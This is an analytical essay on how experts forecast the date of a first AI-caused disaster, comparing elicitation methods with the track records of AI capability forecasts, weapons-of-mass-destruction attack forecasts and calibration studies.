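To find out which answer is wrong, the interviewer offers the expert two bets. One pays if the first such event happens by the end of 2035, and the other pays the same amount if it happens between 2036 and 2050. Neither pays if there is no event by 2050, so the choice tests the date, not the probability that an event happens at all. The expert immediately picks the later bet, explaining that companies will have given AI control of far more infrastructure by then. The expert is still comfortable with 60%, so the date moves to late 2038.

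The expert had probably given 2035 as the year when such events start to seem plausible, rather than as a median. Further questions might reveal other hidden assumptions. The next table shows how each of four answers would, on its own, change the revised forecast.

| What the expert says | Occurrence probability | Conditional median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 60% by 2050 | Late 2038 |
| "I was counting air strikes planned with AI", which the question excludes | 47% by 2050 | Mid-2040 |
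| "I can't see why the window should close before 2100" | 96% by 2100 | Spring 2045 |
| "I was dating a typical event, not the first" | 60% by 2050 | Spring 2036 |
| "I forgot the new safety rules I expect in 2036" | 43% by 2050 | Late 2036 |

In the row on air strikes, the strikes are assumed to make up half of the expert's yearly risk before 2036 and a quarter of it afterwards. Removing them cuts the early risk by a larger share than the later risk, so the date moves later. The third row extends the 4.5% yearly chance to the end of the century.

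In the row on typical events, disasters can recur, and half of all those expected by 2050 will have happened by late 2038. That fits a steady yearly risk of just under 4%, which puts the conditional median for the first disaster in spring 2036. It also brings the chance of a disaster by the end of 2035 back up to about 29%, so the interviewer would need to check whether the expert still objects to that figure. The interviewer should also ask whether the expert thinks a qualifying event has already happened, because the question would then need to be about the next one.

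The last row assumes that the new rules halve the yearly risk from 2036. The rules lower the probability of a disaster but bring the conditional date forward by two years, because the only disasters they prevent are those that would happen in 2036 or later. A reader who saw the date without the lower probability might think that the expert had become more worried. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that forecasters estimate how outcomes would change under different policies, so the interviewer could ask for one forecast with the rules and one without.

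### Polish without accuracy

Expert interviews can narrow the range of forecasts without necessarily making them more accurate. *Structured expert elicitation to inform long-term survival extrapolations using alternative parametric distributions* (Ayers, Cope and colleagues, 2022) used a version of SHELF with six specialists to predict survival after a new blood-cancer treatment. Without the specialists, seven statistical models estimated three-year survival at 11% to 39%. Adding the group's judgement narrowed the range to 29–33%. The models agreed more closely because the same six people's opinions constrained all of them, so if those people were wrong, every model would be wrong in the same direction.

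Practice also falls short of the guidance. Forsyth and colleagues found six published studies and four submissions to NICE that used structured interviews to estimate long-term survival. The experts did not appear to have discussed how the risk of death would change over time in any of the ten. Forsyth and colleagues call the current methods and reporting "not fit for purpose". Oakley and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfectly run interview can't be checked against a correct answer, because nobody can say what probability distribution an expert's knowledge should produce.

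Supporters answer that someone has to make the decision anyway, and that the usual alternative is to ask a few experts which curve looks plausible, which is also a judgement but leaves no record of the evidence, disagreements or uncertainty. They can also point out that medical forecasts can eventually be checked against results. *Integrating expert opinion with clinical trial data to extrapolate long-term survival* compared experts' estimates with later trial results and found most of them close, if somewhat pessimistic. People who interview experts about AI disasters can't yet check their forecasts this way.

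The interview above supports a smaller claim, that further questions can bring a recorded forecast closer to what the expert believes. If the expert's first answers had gone straight into a published table, readers would have calculated a 30% chance by 2035 and attributed it to someone who believed 20%. The interview gives no reason to think that late 2038 is closer to the truth than 2035, because the expert's date moved by three years without any new fact about AI.

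## How dated forecasts have turned out

Researchers can't judge how accurately experts predict when an AI disaster would happen, because there is no large set of dated forecasts of AI harm whose periods have ended. The closest substitutes are forecasts of AI capabilities, forecasts of attacks with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the accuracy scores of people who forecast political events.

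### Early events are counted first

Analysts can score a conditional date only if the event happens. If they check the forecasts before the window closes, they can score only those for events that happened early.

Imagine 100 unrelated questions, each asking whether and when a disaster will happen between the start of 2026 and the end of 2050. A forecaster gives each disaster a 50% chance and expects constant risk, so every conditional median falls in spring 2036. If the forecaster is exactly right about the risk, the disasters should be spread out as follows.

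| Period | Disasters |
|---|---|
| 2026 to 2030 | 13 |
| 2031 to spring 2036 | 12 |
| Spring 2036 to 2050 | 25 |
| None by the end of 2050 | 50 |

An analyst who checks at the end of 2030 can compare the forecasts with only the 13 disasters that have happened by then. All 13 came before their median dates, by almost eight years on average, so the forecasts look much too late even though they are perfectly calibrated. The other 37 disasters haven't happened yet, and most of them will come after their median dates.

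The same check can even lead the analyst to recommend a correction in the wrong direction. Suppose another forecaster had put all 100 medians at the end of 2031, more than four years too early. The 13 disasters would still have come before their median dates, and the analyst would advise this forecaster to choose earlier dates.

A safer check is to compare the number of events with the number the forecasts imply. The accurate forecaster expected 13 disasters by the end of 2030. The forecaster with medians in 2031 expected about 21, if the early part of the distribution is spread evenly, and a count as low as 13 would then be rare. But the count depends on both the timing and the probability that each disaster happens at all, so 13 disasters would also fit a 26% chance of each disaster and a conditional median at the end of 2030. To test the timing alone, an analyst can cut off the forecaster's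 distribution at the date of the check. If the accurate forecaster's distribution is cut off at the end of 2030, its median is in spring 2028, so about half of the 13 disasters should have come before then.

Some questions avoid the problem because they can be answered by a known date, whether progress is fast or slow. They include questions about the level of something on a fixed day, such as an AI system's test score, and questions about whether an event happens by a deadline.

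### AI progress came sooner than most forecasters expected

The 2022 tournament that produced forecasts of AI catastrophe also included short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. Four of those 38 were about AI. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what happened.

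| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The three questions about scores are fair tests because they would have had answers even if progress had been slow. The Olympiad question was about which year AI would reach the gold standard, so it has an answer this soon only because AI got there early. That makes it weaker evidence than the 2.3% figure suggests, but it fits the pattern of the other three.

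The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. So the tournament's forecasters didn't underestimate new technology in general.

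Surveys of AI researchers give a longer record. In 2016, 352 of them estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a high-school history essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded their answers in 2023. He found that 11 milestones had a median date of 2023 or earlier and 11 had happened, but only five were in both groups. The researchers were therefore right about the overall pace but poor at predicting which milestones would come first.

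According to Alexander, nine milestones came earlier than forecast in the 2022 repeat of the survey, and none came later. That looks far worse than the original survey's record, but the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could have been late by 2023.

A better test uses the dates by which the researchers gave each milestone a 10% chance. At most about three of the 32 milestones should have happened before those dates, and eight did. The excess is real, but the eight misses aren't independent. Three of the nine early milestones, including AI beating professional poker players, had already happened when the survey took place, so the researchers were unaware of recent results. ChatGPT achieved five more about three months after the survey. The grading is also debatable, since Alexander counts two milestones as achieved when grading the 2016 survey but not the 2022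 one.

He suspects that many researchers choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, whatever the current year. Between the surveys, which were six years apart, the median date for a milestone moved three years later. Some drift is reasonable, because a forecast date should move later while nothing happens, but not for milestones that AI has already reached.

In the 2016 survey, the median date for AI proving theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals was 2066. In the 2022 survey, it was 2037. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The 2016 forecast was therefore about forty years too late, which nobody could have known when grading it in 2023.

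The Riemann hypothesis is also one of the Millennium Prize Problems. In 2025 the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. That was a fairly good forecast for an event that happened. The timing is more surprising. If the event were equally likely at any time until it happened, a 60% chance by 2040 would imply a chance of less than 10% by November 2026, and a median date in 2031 if it happened by 2040. But this is one question out of dozens, and it stands out because it was settled early. Most of the panel's other long-range questions can't be checked yet.

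The panel's forecast of AI time horizons is easier to judge. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how many hours the task would take a skilled person. When the panel's eighth survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what the record would be by the end of the year, and the median answer was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

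METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, gives time horizons of up to 27 hours. That figure is for 50% success on a new, harder set of tasks, so it can't be compared directly with the panel's forecast. The report estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If the time horizon for 80% success has grown at that rate since May, it passed eight hours in October and will be about 14 hours at the end of 2026, four times the experts' forecast. The median expert had given even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028.

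Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Their median forecasts were very close on tests of advanced mathematics (40% against an actual 40.7%) and machine-learning research (1.1 against 1.13), too high on a programming test (88% against 80.9%), and too low on a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%).

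Most of these people had found the survey through the social media posts and newsletter of AI Digest, which ran it, and half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those with the earliest dates for such AI did no better than the rest of the group, so the group's success may not show that people who expect fast progress forecast it best. The survey also covered only about a year, which left less time for errors to build up.

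The group did less well on AI's effects outside the laboratory. It expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. It expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. It gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to "high", which OpenAI did. Many forecasters had doubted that AI could give much help to people with only basic training. Of these forecasts, the one about OpenAI's risk rating comes nearest to AI harm, but the rating describes what a model could help someone do, not an actual attack.

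### Feared attacks came late or not at all

Experts on weapons of mass destruction have been making dated forecasts of disaster for longer than AI experts have, and some of their deadlines have passed. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) contains the best-known set. Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent questions to 132 specialists. The 85 who replied estimated the probability of four kinds of attack within five years and within ten.

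| Attack | Average, 5 years | Average, 10 years | Median, 10 years | Share of the 10-year risk in the first 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 16.4% | 29.2% | 20% | 56% |
| Major biological attack by terrorists | 19.7% | 32.6% | 20% | 60% |
| Major chemical attack by terrorists | 20.1% | 30.5% | 15% | 66% |
| Radioactive "dirty bomb" | 27.1% | 39.8% | 40% | 68% |

Almost two decades after the survey, none of these attacks had happened, and Booker, Baxter and Scouras conclude in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024) that the experts were poor predictors.

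The evidence for that verdict is weaker than it looks. An event with a 20% chance of happening within ten years should not happen in four cases out of five, so the absence of a nuclear attack hardly counts against the median expert. Booker and colleagues calculate that the experts' average five-year answer implies a 61% chance of no nuclear attack in fifteen years, which makes no attack the more likely outcome.

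The four forecasts together are a stronger test. If the attacks were independent, the ten-year averages would imply a 20% chance that none of the four happened, and the medians would imply 33%. Extending the five-year averages over fifteen years lowers the chance to 8%. But the attacks aren't independent, as Lugar warned, because a group that failed to obtain one kind of weapon might have failed with the others for the same reasons. He roughly estimated a combined risk of up to 70% over ten years, which leaves at least a 30% chance of no attack. The record therefore suggests that the experts overstated the danger, but it is far from proof.

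Individual answers are easier to fault. Four of the 79 people who answered the ten-year nuclear question gave a probability of 100%, and they were wrong. Others may have used percentages loosely. Across the eight questions about attacks, Booker and colleagues found that about 12% of answers were between 50% and 59%, compared with about 4% in each neighbouring range. They suspect that many of these answers were exactly 50%, which people often choose when they have no idea. If so, the averages partly reflect ignorance, and the medians are a better guide to what a typical expert believed.

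Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear policy, made the opposite mistake by treating the probabilities as predictions that attacks would happen. After four years without an attack, it suggested that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for the five-year estimates to be valid. The highest of those averages was 27.1%, so the most likely outcome for each kind of attack was that it wouldn't happen.

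The clearest error in the survey was in forecasting how many more countries would have nuclear weapons. The median expert expected two more within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. Only North Korea, which tested its first bomb in 2006, was added in those twenty years. The forecast was close at five years and six times too high at twenty. Only three of the 63 people who answered the twenty-year question expected fewer than two new nuclear countries. This question is a fairer test than those about attacks because its answer is a number rather than a single yes or no.

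Some forecasts from that period were much more alarming. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year at 20%, though he added that it could be 10%. Arms Control Wonk (2007) noted that a 20% annual risk implies a risk of nearly 90% over ten years and 99% over twenty, and estimated the true annual risk at about a tenth of Garwin's figure. The chance of no explosion in the 17 years to 2024 would be about 2% if the annual risk were 20%, and 71% if it were 2%. Garwin spoke only about the coming year, so the absence of an explosion since then is stronger evidence against repeating his figure every year than against his original forecast.

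*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) examined a study in which futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chance that various groups would carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. One attack appears to have occurred, whereas their probabilities add up to 1.23 expected attacks using the low end of their ranges, 2.75 using the midpoints and 5.4 using the high end.

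Clancy thinks this outcome fits the low estimates better but admits that it is weak evidence. If attacks happen independently, the chance of seeing no more than one is about one in four when 2.75 are expected, and only 3% when 5.4 are expected. The outcome therefore counts against the high estimates but not clearly against the middle ones.

A forecast based only on past incidents, without expert opinion, might have been the most accurate. The original study, START's *Anatomizing Chemical and Biological Non-State Adversaries*, includes a data set on terrorist organisations with one use or attempted use of a biological weapon from 1998 to 2007. Predicting the same number for 2013 to 2022 would have been correct, although the counts for the two periods may not cover exactly the same groups and incidents.

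### Reasons experts might overstate danger

Booker and colleagues quote the journalist Carl Bialik, who argued in 2005 that arms experts are naturally biased towards overstating risk, because a greater danger makes their expertise more valuable and can bring them funding. They also quote the philosopher Michael Huemer, who thinks that the people most worried about national security are the most likely to make a career of it. Lugar could have added to this bias by picking specialists whose opinions he valued. He wrote that his study was "not meant to be a scientific poll".

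Clancy found a sign in the 2022 tournament that the participants most worried about AI were pessimistic in general. They gave a 0.14% chance that a natural disaster, such as an asteroid strike or a supervolcano, would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, while those least worried about AI gave 0.01%. Views about AI shouldn't affect anyone's estimate of asteroids, so either the first group is too pessimistic or the second is too optimistic. Clancy suspects the first group is too pessimistic, because pessimists have a reason to study catastrophes, and superforecasters who are too optimistic get corrected when their forecasts turn out wrong.

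The weapons experts' warnings may have helped to prevent the attacks. By 2005 the United States and Russia had destroyed 6,624 nuclear warheads under a programme that Lugar helped to create, and 79% of the experts wanted their own governments to spend more on such work. If governments acted on the warnings, a forecast of 20% might have been right when the experts made it and too high a few years later. Nobody knows what would have happened without those measures, so the record can't show whether the experts exaggerated the danger or governments reduced it.

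### Calibration in forecasting tournaments

Forecasters can be well calibrated under the right conditions. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) covers 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions about world events, such as whether Greece would leave the euro. Their confidence was only about 3 percentage points higher than their accuracy. The gap was 1 point among those who had about an hour of training and worked in online teams. As the forecasters learned more about a question, their confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate.

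Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political experts was much less encouraging. The experts were persistently overconfident and no more accurate than people forecasting outside their own field. Moore and colleagues suggest that the experts lacked rewards for accuracy, training in the use of probabilities, practice, and above all quick and clear feedback.

People who forecast the date of an AI disaster can get the same training as tournament forecasters and some of the same rewards, but not the same feedback. Tournament forecasters can learn from their errors because they see dozens of questions settled within a year, while an expert who predicts a disaster in 2035 may wait a decade for a single result.

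Forecasting AI may also be harder than forecasting politics. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened, but by about 30% less on the AI questions. This could be because AI is less predictable, or because Metaculus chose harder questions about it.

Evidence on forecasts made several years ahead is scarce. Clancy describes a study in which academics and superforecasters predicted the effects that aid projects would have two to nine years after the projects began. The two groups' best guesses were about equally accurate, but superforecasters were better at giving ranges that contained the true result. Quartiles for a conditional date also give a range, so the finding is some reason to trust superforecasters' quartiles more than specialists'. But aid projects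 differ from an AI disaster in that many have been tried before and researchers can measure the effects of each one.

The 2022 tournament's short-term questions didn't show whether to trust superforecasters or experts more on distant risks, because the two groups were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Individuals in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no more accurate than extending the trend.

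The participants who were most accurate on these questions were not clearly more or less worried about long-term catastrophe than the least accurate. A reader therefore can't settle the dispute about AI risk by trusting the forecasters with the best short-term records.

### Which record applies to AI harm?

AI systems reached many abilities sooner than most forecasters expected, while the attacks that security experts feared happened less often than they expected or not at all. People can therefore cite whichever record supports their view, whether they expect early AI disasters or doubt them.

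Those who expect early disasters argue that the danger depends on what AI can do, so if it can plan a cyberattack or help to design a virus years earlier than forecast, the harm should come earlier too. They can also argue that AI may remove the obstacle that has held back biological attacks. Clancy cites a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who found that the main barrier to biological weapons had been the difficulty of the research, not access to materials. An AI system that teaches laboratory skills could lower that barrier, and the attacks of 2013 to 2022 would then be a poor guide to those of the 2030s.

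Sceptics answer that the ability to cause a disaster is seldom enough to bring one about. Nuclear weapons had existed for sixty years when Lugar's experts made their forecasts, and terrorists still didn't obtain one. Companies spend billions of dollars to make AI more capable, but nobody makes a comparable effort to cause a disaster, and many people work to prevent one. Sceptics also suspect that AI experts are as prone to pessimism as weapons experts. The 2026 panel only weakly supports that suspicion. Superforecasters gave a major harm event a higher probability than the experts did, so a bias found only in experts can't explain the panel's high figure. The suspicion is more plausible for much larger catastrophes, to which superforecasters have given lower probabilities than experts.

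The records differ from AI harm in other ways. Forecasters can extend the trend in test scores, but a disaster either happens or doesn't. The weapons forecasts were about deliberate attacks by small groups that governments were trying to stop, whereas the panel's harm event could also be an accident. For example, a faulty AI system could shut down a hospital network, and such errors could become more common as more organisations use AI. The panel's threshold of 50 deaths is also far below the toll of a nuclear explosion in a city.

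Neither record tests a conditional date for harm. Lugar's experts implied one, since their average answers put 56% to 68% of the ten-year risk in the first five years. They thought that a nuclear attack, if one happened within the ten years, would more likely than not happen before the end of 2009. None happened, so nobody can know whether their timing was right.

The table shows how the panel's harm forecast would change if either record applied. The midpoint forecasts of biological attacks were 2.75 times the number that happened, so the first correction divides the panel's yearly risk by 2.75. AI's faster progress gives no such figure for harm, so the second correction doubles the yearly risk only as an illustration. The table assumes constant risk from the time of the survey.

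| Assumption | Chance by the end of 2035 | Chance by the end of 2050 | Conditional median |
|---|---|---|---|
| The panel's own answers | 31% | 62% | Late 2035 |
| Yearly risk 2.75 times lower | 13% | 30% | Late 2037 |
| Yearly risk twice as high | 53% | 86% | Mid-2033 |

The choice of record moves the conditional median by about four years, but nearly triples the chance of a harm event by 2050 and quadruples the chance by 2035. A correction that applied only to some years would move the median more. For example, if AI's faster progress brought forward a dangerous period that the panel expected in the 2040s, the median could become much earlier with little change in the overall probability.

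The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament reaches its deadline in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. The deadline for the panel's harm forecast is 2050.
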